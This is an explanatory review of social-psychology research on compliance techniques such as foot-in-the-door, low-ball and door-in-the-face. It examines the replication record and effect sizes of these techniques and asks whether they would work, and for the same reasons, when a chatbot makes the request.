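# Do human compliance techniques work when the persuader is an AI chatbot?

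## What compliance research found and what transfer to a machine would mean

Compliance techniques are ways of making or ordering requests so that more people agree to them. Salespeople, fundraisers and campaigners have long used them, and social psychologists have studied them in experiments since the 1960s. Some depend on the order of requests. A fundraiser may ask for something small before asking for something larger (foot-in-the-door), or ask for so much that people refuse and then ask for less (door-in-the-face). Others depend on the person asking, who may wear a uniform, offer a compliment or mention that most of the neighbours have already agreed.

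A chatbot can make the same requests in the same order. Some chatbots follow a script, while others use a large language model, an AI system that has learned from text to compose its own replies, and can fit a request to what the person has just said. In the classic experiments, a person made the requests. Whether the results hold when a machine asks should be considered separately for each technique, because the techniques differ in how strong the human evidence is and in why they are thought to work. Language models also respond to such wording when people use it on them, but that is a separate subject from how people respond to chatbots.

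### Compliance, persuasion and attitude change

Compliance is doing what someone has asked, whether or not one's opinion has changed. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, a review of the field, describe it as acquiescence to a request, whether stated or implied. A political advertisement that praises a candidate without asking for a vote still counts as a request, because viewers recognise that someone is urging them to vote for the candidate. Obedience differs because the asker's power comes from a position in a hierarchy.

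An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, from favourable to unfavourable. Albarracin and Shavitt (2018), in *Attitudes and Attitude Change*, deliberately exclude behaviour from this definition because liking a candidate does not guarantee a vote. A belief is a thought about the thing, for example that the candidate would cut taxes. Persuasion is a broader term for any change in attitude, belief or behaviour that communication causes. Kenrick, Neuberg and Cialdini (2005), in the textbook *Social Psychology*, use the term more narrowly, counting only private changes in attitude or belief. By their definition, an employee who signs a petition for the boss's favourite candidate just to win the boss's approval has not been persuaded. A drawback of the broader definition is that a study can report "persuasion" when it has measured only donations, or only answers on a rating scale.

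Compliance and attitude change can each occur without the other. Suppose a volunteer at a market stall asks passers-by for £5 for the local animal shelter. Tom pays because he is late and paying is the quickest way past the stall, but his opinion of the shelter stays the same. Aisha stops to listen and decides that the shelter does more good than she had thought, but she gives nothing because she has no money to spare. Counting the donations would miss Aisha's change of attitude, and a questionnaire about attitudes would miss Tom's compliance. If a chatbot on the shelter's website made the request, a rise in donations would likewise not show whether it had changed anyone's mind.

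### Cialdini's principles

The best-known catalogue of what makes people say yes comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. It began with six principles and now has seven, which Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, a page from Cialdini's own training company, lists:

- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return what they have received.
- Commitment and consistency: people who have said or done something tend to act and think in line with it.
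- Social proof: people look to what others do, above all when they are unsure.
- Authority: people follow those who seem to be credible experts.
- Liking: people prefer to say yes to those they like.
- Scarcity: people want more of what they can have less of.
- Unity, the later addition: people say yes more readily to those they regard as their own.

Cialdini derived the original six principles from observation rather than theory. According to Rhoads and Cialdini's *The Business of Influence*, he used participant observation to learn which methods marketers, fundraisers and salespeople most often taught and used. His reasoning was evolutionary. People whose income depends on agreement drop the methods that fail, or go out of business, and they teach trainees the methods that work. Methods that persist across many trades should therefore point to the rules people use to decide.

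That argument is a good guide to where to look but weaker as proof, because a habit that makes no difference can also survive, and a salesperson seldom learns what the customer would have done without it. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, gives the example of a shoe seller who pretends to have trouble finding the right size and returns minutes later with the last pair. A customer who buys the shoes might have bought them anyway. Only an experiment that randomly chooses which customers see the act can show whether it affects sales.

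Psychologists ran such experiments, often in the field and often on a small scale. In the 1975 study that made door-in-the-face famous, researchers approached 72 students on a campus. Rhoads and Cialdini cite a 1995 study in which department store clerks used the six principles in their sales talk, and each principle raised clothing purchases.

Even some people who accept most of the findings criticize the list of principles. Dolinski objects that it has no good place for techniques that rely on emotion, a moment of thoughtlessness or people's self-regard. He adds that researchers still disagree about the psychological cause behind many individual techniques. It is safest to treat the principles as names for families of techniques, and to test whether a principle such as reciprocity explains a given result.

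### How to read the experiments

Suppose a charity randomly assigns 200 people to two equal groups. It sends one group a plain request, and 20 of the 100 agree. It sends the other group the same request with a compliance technique added, and 30 agree. The difference between 30% and 20% is 10 percentage points (pp). In relative terms, the increase is 50%, and a reader who sees only that figure may imagine a much larger effect. Rhoads and Cialdini give both figures for a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, on enclosing money with postal surveys. The gift raised the return rate by 65%, or 19 pp.

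Two groups of 100 will differ somewhat by luck alone. A 95% confidence interval is calculated so that, if a study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. For the charity, the interval runs from about −2 to +22 pp, so the data are consistent with a technique that doubles agreement and with one that has no effect. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 6 and 14 pp. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when luck alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

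Studies of attitudes record answers on a scale, which may have seven points in one study and a hundred in another. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between the two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. The result is a standardised effect size called *d*. Albarracin and Shavitt explain that a *d* of 0.24 means about 59% of those who received a message hold a more favourable attitude than the middle person among those who did not. If the message had no effect, the figure would be 50%. Across the research they review, a single message or programme typically shifts attitudes by a *d* of about 0.22, which is small. Some changes are much larger. In one experiment, 99% of participants accepted climate change after instruction on how global warming works, up from 50% before, though Albarracin and Shavitt note that this was a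 relatively simple belief to change. Another common measure is the correlation *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. The charity's result comes to an *r* of about 0.12, or a *d* of between 0.2 and 0.3 depending on the conversion method.

None of these numbers helps if researchers decided what to report after seeing the data. A team might record donations, signatures and promises, then report only the one that showed an effect. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, cites a 2011 demonstration by Simmons and colleagues that widely used practices can raise the risk of a false positive from the nominal 5% to more than 50% in some scenarios. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before they collect data, so that readers can check the paper against the plan.

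Publication bias distorts the record at a later stage. Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, so the average of the published studies comes out too high. In the charity example, with 100 people per group and 20% agreement to the plain request, a difference becomes statistically significant only at about 12 pp. If the technique truly adds 5 pp, every experiment of that size that finds a significant gain will overstate it more than twofold, even if the researchers worked honestly. Pooling such studies in a meta-analysis does not remove the error, because the studies that would correct it are missing. A direct replication, which repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, is a better check, especially if it has many more participants and the researchers will report the result whatever it is.

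### How often social psychology replicates

In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published the best-known check of this kind, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. The group repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals, using the original materials where it could get them and asking the original authors to review each plan. Of the original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all of those effects had been real and of the reported size, about 89 of the repetitions should have succeeded, but only 35 did. The repetitions succeeded for 21 of 42 studies in cognitive psychology, which covers topics such as memory and perception, and for 14 of 55, or about a quarter, in social psychology.

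The average effect size (*r*) also fell, from 0.40 to 0.20 across all the studies and from 0.29 to 0.07 among the social-psychology studies from the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*.

Each finding was retested only once, and a single test can fail by chance or because the people or the setting differed, so the results don't show that three quarters of social psychology is false. The Open Science Collaboration said it had established none of the effects as true and none as false. The general shrinkage in effect sizes is harder to explain by local differences. Publication bias in the original studies would produce it, and the replications were free of that bias because the project reported all of them. The true effect in an old, small and striking experiment is therefore probably much smaller than the published one.

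Some effects disappear when experiments are repeated. FORRT's *Reversals & Replications* is a crowdsourced list of original results alongside later ones, though its compilers warn that they have not consistently validated the entries. In a 1998 study, people prompted to think about professors scored about 13 percentage points higher on a trivia test than people prompted to think about football hooligans. When many laboratories repeated the experiment with 4,493 participants, the gap was 0.02 percentage points.

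This record applies less directly to compliance techniques than it might seem, because the 2015 project drew on articles from 2008, while many of the classic compliance experiments date from the 1960s and 1970s. Oliver Genschow, a social psychologist writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), observes that researchers have mostly not tried to replicate such older work. He suggests this is because the old studies often needed confederates, people who act out a scripted part for the experimenter, and training them takes time and money. Genschow's team repeated the 1975 door-in-the-face study with 410 people in Cologne and found almost the same pattern. The figure of one quarter is therefore a reason for caution about any technique that nobody has retested, but it is no substitute for that technique's own record. Chatbots may make retesting easier, because a scripted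 chatbot can play the confederate inexpensively and give every participant exactly the same words.

### What transfer would mean

When a technique has held up with human askers, saying that it transfers to chatbots may mean that it works when a chatbot uses it, that it works as well as it does for a human, or that it works for the same reason. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others.

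To show that a technique works when a chatbot uses it, researchers need to randomly assign participants to two groups. The chatbot makes a plain request to one group and adds the technique for the other. The plain request is needed to estimate how many people would comply without the technique. If 40% of people donate after a chatbot flatters them, the flattery may have done nothing, because 40% might have donated anyway.

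To show that the technique works as well for a chatbot as for a human, researchers need four groups, which cross the two kinds of asker with the two kinds of request. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Who asks | Plain request | Request with the technique | Gain from the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 20 of 100 agree | 30 of 100 agree | 10 pp |
| Chatbot | 10 of 100 agree | 20 of 100 agree | 10 pp |

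People here refuse the chatbot more often with or without the technique, but the technique adds 10 percentage points to agreement for both the chatbot and the human. An experiment without the control condition would have found 30 percent agreement for the human and 20 percent for the chatbot, and researchers might have concluded that the technique is weaker when a chatbot uses it. The comparison also depends on the scale, because the gains are equal in percentage points, but the technique doubled agreement for the chatbot and raised it by only half for the human.

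The four-cell design needs many participants because it measures a difference between two differences, which combines the random error from all four groups. With 100 people per cell, the confidence interval around the difference between the two gains extends about 15 pp either way, so the table is compatible with a technique that does nothing for a chatbot and with one that helps a chatbot far more than it helps a human. Even with 1,000 people per cell, the margin is about 5 pp. The lack of a significant difference in a small study is therefore poor evidence that humans and machines do equally well. Such comparisons, which statisticians call interactions, also replicate poorly. In the Open Science Collaboration's project, 8 of 37 replicated, compared with 23 of 49 simpler effects.

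The two askers must also be alike in every way except that one is a person and the other a chatbot. If the person telephones and the chatbot types, any difference in compliance could come from the medium instead of the asker. Researchers must also decide whether to vary who writes the messages or who participants believe is writing them, since a chatbot can pass as a person and vice versa.

The hardest claim to establish is that a technique works for the same reason when a chatbot uses it, because researchers often disagree about why it works even between humans. A successful replication does not settle the question, since any rival explanation of the original result could explain the replication equally well, as the Open Science Collaboration pointed out. Dolinski likewise separates the experiments that test whether a technique is effective from a further series to find out why.

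A compliment before a request may raise agreement because people want to please someone they have come to like, or simply because it puts them in a good mood. An experimenter can separate these explanations by having someone other than the asker give the compliment. Most of the gain should remain if good mood is the cause, and disappear if liking for the asker is. Running the same test with a human and with a chatbot would show whether the compliment works the same way for both. A good mood might make people say yes to any asker, while the wish to please might apply only to other people. In that case, equal gains in a four-cell experiment would hide different causes.

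Some researchers expect compliance techniques to work for the same reasons when a chatbot uses them as when a person does, because they think people treat computers as people. Showing that a technique works for a chatbot does not confirm this hypothesis. The reason matters because it determines how far the result generalizes. If users comply with a scripted chatbot because they feel that somebody is waiting for an answer, the technique may stop working once they are sure nobody is. If they comply because the wording makes the request easier to understand, the same wording should work for any asker.

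## Asking for something small first, or hiding the full cost

The foot-in-the-door and low-ball techniques both rely on getting someone to agree early. Foot-in-the-door follows a small request with a larger one, while the low-ball technique keeps the same request but raises its cost. Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, give the example of a car salesperson who agrees on a price with a customer, then "discovers" that the car will cost $500 more. Both techniques take several turns of conversation, so they fit easily into a chatbot's dialogue.

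### Freedman and Fraser's two experiments

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported the first experiments on the foot-in-the-door technique in *Compliance without Pressure* (1966). They ran one by telephone with 156 housewives in Palo Alto, California, picked at random from the directory. A caller who said he was from the California Consumers' Group asked one group to answer a few questions about household soaps, and put the questions to those who agreed. He asked a second group the same thing, but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents and would be in touch if he needed them. He described the organisation and its survey to a third group without asking for anything. A fourth group received no call at this stage. Three days later, a caller asked all the women to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products.

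| First call | Agreed to the two-hour visit |
|---|---|
| Caller requested answers, then asked the questions | 52.8% |
| Caller requested answers, but asked no questions | 33.3% |
| Caller described the survey and requested nothing | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22% |

The full procedure raised agreement by about 31 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 10 to 50 points and roughly 40 women in each group. The 11-point difference between women who were asked only to agree to the survey and women who got no first call could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether agreeing is enough or people must also do what they agreed to do.

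According to Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a teaching blog post about the paper, only about two thirds of the women agreed to answer the soap questions. None of those who refused later agreed to the visit, so the rate among those who answered was about 79%. Comparing that 79% with the control group's 22% would be a mistake, because the control group still includes women who turn down every caller. If a third of women are like that, leaving them out of the control group would by itself raise its rate from 22% to 33%. Freedman and Fraser avoided this error by including the women who refused the survey in their percentages, and they still found a gain.

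In the other experiment, researchers approached every third or fourth home along blocks in Palo Alto. They asked residents either to display a three-inch sign in a window or to sign a petition to California's senators, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. A control group received no small request. Two weeks later, different researchers asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign would have hidden most of the front of the house. These researchers did not know which request a household had received earlier.

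| Small request | Same topic as the huge sign? | Same kind of act? | Agreed to the huge sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display a small safe-driving sign | Yes | Yes | 76% |
| Sign a safe-driving petition | Yes | No | 47% |
| Display a small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | No | Yes | 47% |
| Sign a petition to keep California beautiful | No | No | 47% |
| None | | | Under 20% |

The petition to keep California beautiful is the most informative case. It had nothing to do with road safety or signs, and a different person made the later request, yet agreement was far higher than in the control group. However, the analysis covered only 112 people, or about 22 per group, so the confidence interval for this comparison runs from just above zero to more than 50 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger still, because Freedman and Fraser assigned whole blocks to each condition instead of single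 homes, and neighbours tend to resemble one another.

### Why a small yes might lead to a larger one

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why asking for something small first works, and these lead to different expectations about a machine. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people learn their own attitudes partly by noticing what they do. A woman who signs a stranger's petition may conclude that she supports good causes, which makes her readier to help the next time she is asked. Under this theory, it doesn't matter who asks next, as long as she believes she signed freely.

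People may also agree to the second request because they want to be consistent. If they value consistency for its own sake, this can happen no matter who asks. But if they want to look consistent to others, the second asker has to know that they agreed to the first request, and they have to care what that asker thinks of them.

Another possible explanation is involvement with the issue. A small request about road safety may get people thinking about the subject, so they give more weight to a later request about it. The small favour may also start a relationship with the asker, which makes it harder to refuse them later.

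| Explanation | A different party makes the larger request | The larger request is on a new topic | A machine makes both requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | Works | Works, if both acts seem helpful | Works |
| Wish to look consistent | Works only if the new asker knows of the first yes | Weaker | Works only if people care how they look to the machine |
| Involvement with the issue | Works | Fails | Works |
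| Relation to the asker | Fails | Works | Works only if people relate to the machine socially |

Signing the petition to keep California beautiful made people more willing to take the huge sign, and neither involvement in the issue nor a relationship with the asker can explain this. In *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity* (1976), compliance did not depend on whether the two requests concerned the same issue, which is further evidence against involvement. When the issue was the same, though, adding a persuasive message to the small request increased its effect. Involvement may therefore strengthen the technique even if the technique works without it, which would fit the 76% agreement in Freedman and Fraser's best condition.

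Self-perception is consistent with both results. It also fits an experiment reported in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure* (2003). Burger and Guadagno asked students to sign a letter to the president about aid for the homeless, then telephoned them a few days later about a food drive. The usual foot-in-the-door effect appeared only among students who had a clear idea of who they were. If people say yes because of what they have learned about themselves, it makes sense that those with a clearer idea of who they are respond more predictably.

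Other evidence is less favourable. If people judge themselves by their actions, a more demanding first favour should teach them more about themselves and produce a larger effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the existing studies, did not find this relationship, and judged the theory seriously flawed. Dillard's later field experiment, *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, varied the size of the first request and whether people carried it out or only agreed to it. Its results were compatible with some kind of inference about oneself, but not with the theory in its strict form.

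Dolinski (2009) raised a simpler objection. In two small studies, he found that people face several requests on an ordinary day, granting some and rejecting others. A woman who answered a survey about soap on Monday will probably have refused a few people by Thursday, so it is hard to see why the survey should shape her view of herself more than everything that came after it. The objection is weaker for a chatbot that makes both requests within a minute.

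### The size of the effect and when it reverses

*Compliance and the Four Walls Technique*, an experimental paper on a related method, lists five meta-analyses of the foot-in-the-door technique published between 1983 and 2005, including Beaman and colleagues (1983), Burger (1999) and Pascual and Guéguen (2005). All five found that the technique affects compliance. Dillard and colleagues, also on the list, put the correlation between using the technique and compliance at 0.17 even under the best conditions. If 30% of people would agree to a plain request, this correlation means about 46% would agree with the technique. That would be a useful gain for a charity, but the correlation is only about half that in Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment, which comes to about 0.32.

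Dillard and colleagues found that the technique worked only when the request was prosocial, such as one for a charity or a public cause. If that is right, a chatbot that collects for a food bank has more to gain from asking for something small first than one that sells insurance. The effect also depended on whether the asker offered an incentive for the first favour. Self-perception theory predicts this, because people who receive a reward can attribute their agreement to the reward rather than to the kind of person they are.

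Across the studies that Dillard and colleagues pooled, the delay between the two requests made no difference. But Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied both the delay and the asker. The larger request came either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or someone else. The small request raised agreement in every combination except when the same person asked again immediately, as a chatbot does when it makes both requests in one conversation. People asked this way can easily see that the asker is leading them on, or feel that they have already done their share.

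Some people become less willing to grant a larger request after granting a small one. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, call this a reverse foot-in-the-door effect and link it to how much a person values consistency. Earlier work had shown that the ordinary effect is stronger among people who strongly prefer consistency. An average effect of 0.17 may therefore combine people who become much more willing to agree with others who become less willing.

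In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (2020), Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski report repeating the telephone experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013, with discouraging results. The small request raised agreement in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. They add that nobody has since found an effect as large as the original.

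Agreement with the large request also fell over time, which makes the null results harder to interpret. In its post, Macmillan Learning questions whether any woman today would let five or six strange men into her home after a telephone call. If almost nobody will agree to a request, no technique can show much effect on it. A fairer test of the principle would use a request that people today find about as demanding as Californians found the original one in 1966, though it would no longer be a direct replication. Preregistered replications would settle how much publication bias has inflated the average, but few exist.

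### Raising the cost after the yes

Cialdini, Cacioppo, Bassett and Miller introduced the low-ball technique to psychology in 1978. In their best-known experiment, students agreed to take part in a study and only then learned that it began at seven in the morning. Of these 34 students, 18 turned up, compared with 7 of the 29 who heard the time at the outset. In the other two experiments, the technique raised agreement from 2 in 10 to 6 in 10 and from 15 in 48 to 29 in 48.

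Burger and Caputo combined these experiments with later ones, for a total of 19 comparisons and 1,749 people. Of the people who were low-balled, 53.7% complied, compared with 32.6% of those told the full cost from the start. This difference of 21 percentage points corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, slightly more than for foot-in-the-door. Most of the studies were field experiments on people who did not know they were taking part.

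Burger and Caputo searched only for academic journal articles, so publication bias may have inflated the average. They also pooled the participants from all the studies as if they had come from one large experiment, although the requests ranged from answering maths questions to giving money. Still, the effect does not depend only on very small samples. In the largest comparison, with 160 people in each group, 45% complied after a low-ball, compared with 27.5% without one.

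Hiding the full cost at first seems to work only if the cost then rises modestly. Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) asked people to give $2 to the American Cancer Society, and 26.3% did. Others first agreed to a smaller sum and were then asked for the rest. When the first sum was $1.50, 40.5% gave the full $2. The share fell to 18.9% when the first sum was $1, and to 10.8% when it was 50 cents. People who notice a large jump may suspect a trick and refuse on principle, or they may compare the full amount with the first sum and find it too high.

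Burger and Caputo looked for the same pattern elsewhere and pooled five comparisons in which the cost rose by at least half. Compliance was 27.6% with the low-ball and 35.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. This group included all four published comparisons in which the technique failed. However, they took the cut-off from Wang and colleagues' results and then included those results in the pool, so the pattern still needs an independent test.

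Explicitly agreeing to the first request also matters. In two experiments by Burger and Cornelius (2003), the asker interrupted some people before they could answer the first request. These people had heard the better offer and may have been about to accept it, but they agreed to the worse one significantly less often than people who had said yes aloud to the first. Hearing the better offer therefore doesn't explain the whole effect.

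Burger and Caputo consider three reasons why people might keep to the spoken yes. They may feel committed to the action, feel they owe the asker what they promised, or worry about looking insincere or cheap if they back out. Cialdini and colleagues favoured the first explanation, partly because the technique worked only when people had freely chosen to agree. Burger and Caputo reply that the other two explanations would also require a free choice.

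Changing the asker better separates commitment to the action from obligation to the person. In two experiments by Burger and Petty (1981), the low-ball effect shrank or disappeared when a different person announced the higher cost. Someone committed only to the action should have gone ahead whoever was asking. The foot-in-the-door technique still worked when the asker changed, in Freedman and Fraser's sign experiment and in an experiment by Chartrand and colleagues. Obligation to a particular person therefore seems to matter more for the low-ball than for the foot-in-the-door, which gives more reason to doubt that the low-ball will work for a machine.

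### When a web page or a chatbot asks

Foot-in-the-door can work without a person speaking or writing to the target. In Guéguen and Jacob's *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), 1,008 people from email lists were invited to visit a humanitarian organisation's website. Some went straight to a donation request, while others were first asked to sign a petition. The groups differed only in whether the petition came first, and those who saw it first complied with the donation request more often. No program conversed with the visitors, though they may still have felt that they were answering the people behind the organisation.

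Adam, Wessel and Benlian tested the foot-in-the-door technique in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance* (2020). They recruited Germans through Facebook groups and had each ask a bank's chatbot whether a debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked the user to fill in a questionnaire that took five to seven minutes. In the foot-in-the-door condition, it first asked the user to rate the conversation with one to five stars.

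The experiment also varied how human the chatbot seemed. One version called itself Alex, wrote in the first person, asked how the user was and responded to the answer. The other version did none of this. The final analysis covered 153 people.

| Chatbot's wording | Questionnaire request only | Star rating first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% agreed | 77% agreed | 14 pp |
| Humanlike | 84% agreed | 95% agreed | 11 pp |

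Adam and colleagues report that the star rating multiplied the odds of agreement by 2.5 and humanlike wording multiplied them by 4.0, both statistically significant results. Odds are the number of people who agree divided by the number who refuse, and they exaggerate differences when most people agree. Adam and colleagues describe users who gave the star rating as "more than twice as likely" to accept the questionnaire, but in the plain version they were about 1.2 times as likely, since agreement rose from 63% to 77%.

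A more serious problem is that Adam and colleagues removed 22 users who declined to give a star rating, because they thought a refusal might work against the technique. The groups that received only the questionnaire request had no such filter, so they kept any users who were unwilling to give feedback at all. If the groups were of about equal size, average agreement was 86% with the star rating and 74% without it. If all 22 refusers had stayed in the analysis and had also turned down the questionnaire, as the refusers did in Freedman and Fraser's telephone experiment, the 86% would have fallen to about 67%. About seven of the 22 would have had to accept the questionnaire just to match the 74%. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence for foot-in-the-door than it appears from the headline figures, and a bank that used the star rating might collect no more questionnaires than before.

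The analysis also left out 97 people, almost a third of those who began, because they failed at least one check on whether they had noticed features of the conversation. One of these asked whether the chatbot had requested feedback twice. Users who barely registered the star rating may be the ones it affected least, so leaving them out could inflate the result further. The experiment recorded only whether people clicked "Yes" or "No". The conversation then ended for everyone, so it is unclear how many would have completed the questionnaire the chatbot offered.

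The 22 exclusions do not affect the result for humanlike wording in the same way, because users in both versions could refuse the star rating. Humanlike wording also raised agreement from 63% to 84% among users who never saw a star rating. A statistical analysis indicated that the wording did so by increasing social presence, the sense of human contact in the conversation.

Adam and colleagues expected the star rating to have a larger effect on users who felt more social presence, because those users would care more about looking consistent to the chatbot. They found no significant difference and concluded that the technique works because people privately want to be consistent. This would mean that self-perception matters more than any relation to the asker, but the evidence is weak. With 153 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, and users of the humanlike version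 already agreed so often that the star rating could add little.

There was no human asker for comparison. The average gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16, close to the 0.17 that Dillard and colleagues found for people, but the requests and participants differ, and the exclusions probably inflated the chatbot's figure. The gain is also surprising because the same chatbot made both requests with no delay between them, a combination that failed for Chartrand and colleagues. Adam and colleagues made the larger request a continuation of the smaller one, a format they note had often succeeded in earlier research. A star rating followed by more questions about the same conversation may seem like a single task and so arouse less suspicion.

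The chatbot was also scripted. IBM's Watson Assistant interpreted what users typed and selected a prepared answer, so everyone in a condition had much the same conversation. A large language model could choose a small request to suit the user, respond to a refusal, or extend the two steps into a long series of promises, as in commitment escalation. This flexibility might increase compliance, or it might make the intention to persuade easier to spot. An experiment to test this would need to include everyone who refused the first step in its analysis.

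Testing the low-ball with chatbots could also help explain why it works. Many customer-service conversations begin with a chatbot and pass to an employee. Suppose a customer agrees to the chatbot's price and the employee then announces a higher one. The customer should still be inclined to accept if they feel committed to the purchase, but not if they felt bound only to the chatbot. If they are mainly worried about looking insincere, the outcome should depend on whether the employee has seen that they agreed to the first price.

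## Asking for too much first, and returning favours

Door-in-the-face follows a refused request with a smaller one, unlike the low-ball technique, which makes a request more demanding after people have agreed to it. The usual explanation for door-in-the-face is the norm of reciprocity. Because the asker has given way, the other person feels they ought to as well. Doing someone a favour or confiding in them can create the same sense of debt. Programmers can easily script all of these for a chatbot, but it is less clear that people can feel indebted to one.

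### The zoo-trip experiments

Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced the technique in 1975 with three experiments at Arizona State University. In the first, they approached 72 students on campus. They asked a third of them to work unpaid with young offenders for two hours a week, for at least two years. Everyone refused. The researchers then asked these students to take a group of the offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 50% agreed. Among students who heard only the zoo request, 17% agreed. The rest heard descriptions of both requests and could then choose either, and 25% agreed to the zoo trip.

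The main difference is 33 percentage points, based on 12 of 24 students agreeing in one group and 4 of 24 in another. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 58 points, so the technique might have raised agreement modestly or quadrupled it. The comparison with students who heard both requests is weaker, with an interval from about −1 to 51 points, so the experiment cannot show that refusing the large request did more than hearing about it.

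In the second experiment, some students refused the large request and then heard the zoo request from somebody else. Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues (2023), in *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?*, report that 10.5% of this group agreed, compared with 31.5% of students who heard only the zoo request. The drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign that hearing the large request first increased agreement. This fits the reciprocity explanation, because the second asker had not given anything up.

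The third experiment tested whether simply asking twice would do as well. One group heard a request about as small as the zoo trip before the zoo request itself. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, chose this experiment for their direct replication in Cologne. They calculated that they needed 395 people and approached 410, of whom 317 were women. Passages of their paper quoted by readers on the annotation site Hypothesis (2021) give the share who agreed to the zoo trip:

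| What people heard | Arizona | Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| Large request, then the zoo request | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| Similar small request, then the zoo request | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Zoo request only | 33.3% | 37.9% |

The technique raised compliance over the plain request by 21 percentage points in Arizona and 13 in Cologne. With 24 students per group, the Arizona difference could have been luck. The Cologne difference is statistically significant (p = 0.034), though its confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 25 points. Genschow and colleagues left out the few people who accepted the large request, which probably makes the estimate slightly too low because it removes especially willing people from only one group.

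This replication is good evidence that the effect is real, at least among students who stop to talk to a stranger. It is the only replication of the 1975 paper listed in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications.

Genschow and colleagues regard their result as support for the reciprocity explanation. Their comparison rules out persistence as the cause, because people who heard two small requests were no more willing than people who heard one. Other explanations remain possible, because someone who has just refused two years of volunteering may feel guilty or find two hours trivial by comparison. Neither reaction requires a sense that the asker has made a concession.

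### Agreeing and then doing

Asking for too much first makes people more likely to agree to a smaller request, but it may not make them more likely to carry it out. *'Door-in-the-face' strategy leads to verbal, but not behavioral compliance* (Donovan, 2012) describes a meta-analysis in which Thomas Feeley and two colleagues analysed the two outcomes separately. The technique had a correlation of about 0.13 with agreeing to the request, and a correlation of about 0.05 with doing what was asked, which was not statistically significant.

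An update, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), reports pooled correlations of 0.14 for agreement (89 comparisons) and 0.08 for behaviour (53 comparisons), both now significant. If 30% of people would comply with a plain request, the technique adds about 13 percentage points to the share who agree and 8 to the share who act. The correlation in the first zoo experiment was about 0.35. The effect on behaviour has grown over the decades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have learned to see through the technique.

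In the 2025 review, the technique raised agreement more when few people would have accepted the plain request, and it changed behaviour more when the request was for money than for volunteering. Dillard and colleagues found in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* that it worked only for prosocial requests and only if the smaller request followed soon after the larger one. A chatbot can easily meet the timing condition because it can reply to a refusal within a second.

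Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, reviews further limits found in research on humans. An opening request that seems excessive or illegitimate can make people less likely to agree than a plain request would, and negotiators who notice the tactic trust the other side less. The technique can also backfire among people who think less concretely, according to UT Austin News' *Popular ‘Door-in-the-Face’ Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013). But Jordan also lists studies in which it worked through a medium instead of face to face, so a chatbot's lack of physical presence should not by itself prevent the technique from working.

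### What a machine gives up

Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) illustrate the problem with a story about the comic-strip couple Blondie and Dagwood. Blondie asks to keep a new hat, dress and pair of shoes. When Dagwood refuses, she asks to keep only the hat, which is what she wanted from the start. Her retreat reduces what Dagwood has to pay and also looks like a personal sacrifice. The reciprocity explanation depends on that sacrifice. If a shopping program made the same two proposals, Dagwood would save just as much money, but the program wouldn't be sacrificing anything.

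The technique is therefore harder for a chatbot to use successfully, though perhaps not impossible. When a charity's chatbot asks for £20 a month, is refused, and then asks for a single £5 donation, the charity forgoes money even though the chatbot loses nothing. Donors could still feel that somebody has made a concession if they see the chatbot as the charity's representative, but probably not if they see it as software running through a list of amounts.

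Another explanation is perceptual contrast, in which £5 looks smaller next to £20 a month. This should happen whoever asks, and whether or not the person has refused anything. Of the 24 students who heard both zoo requests before answering, 25% agreed. That is evidence against contrast, but it is weak because the group was so small.

How well guilt would work for a chatbot depends on what people feel guilty about. If people who turn down a food bank feel bad about the families who need it, a chatbot collecting for those families should benefit as much as a human would. If they feel bad about disappointing the asker, they have less reason to feel guilty when the asker is a machine. Jordan also lists social responsibility, the duty to help people in need, which depends more on the cause than on who asks. Guilt and social responsibility both fit the finding that the technique works best for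 prosocial requests.

People who refuse a large request may accept a smaller one afterwards so as not to look mean. This concern with self-presentation should be weaker with a chatbot, unless they care about its opinion or suspect that an employee will read the conversation. Researchers could test this by telling some users that nobody will see their answers.

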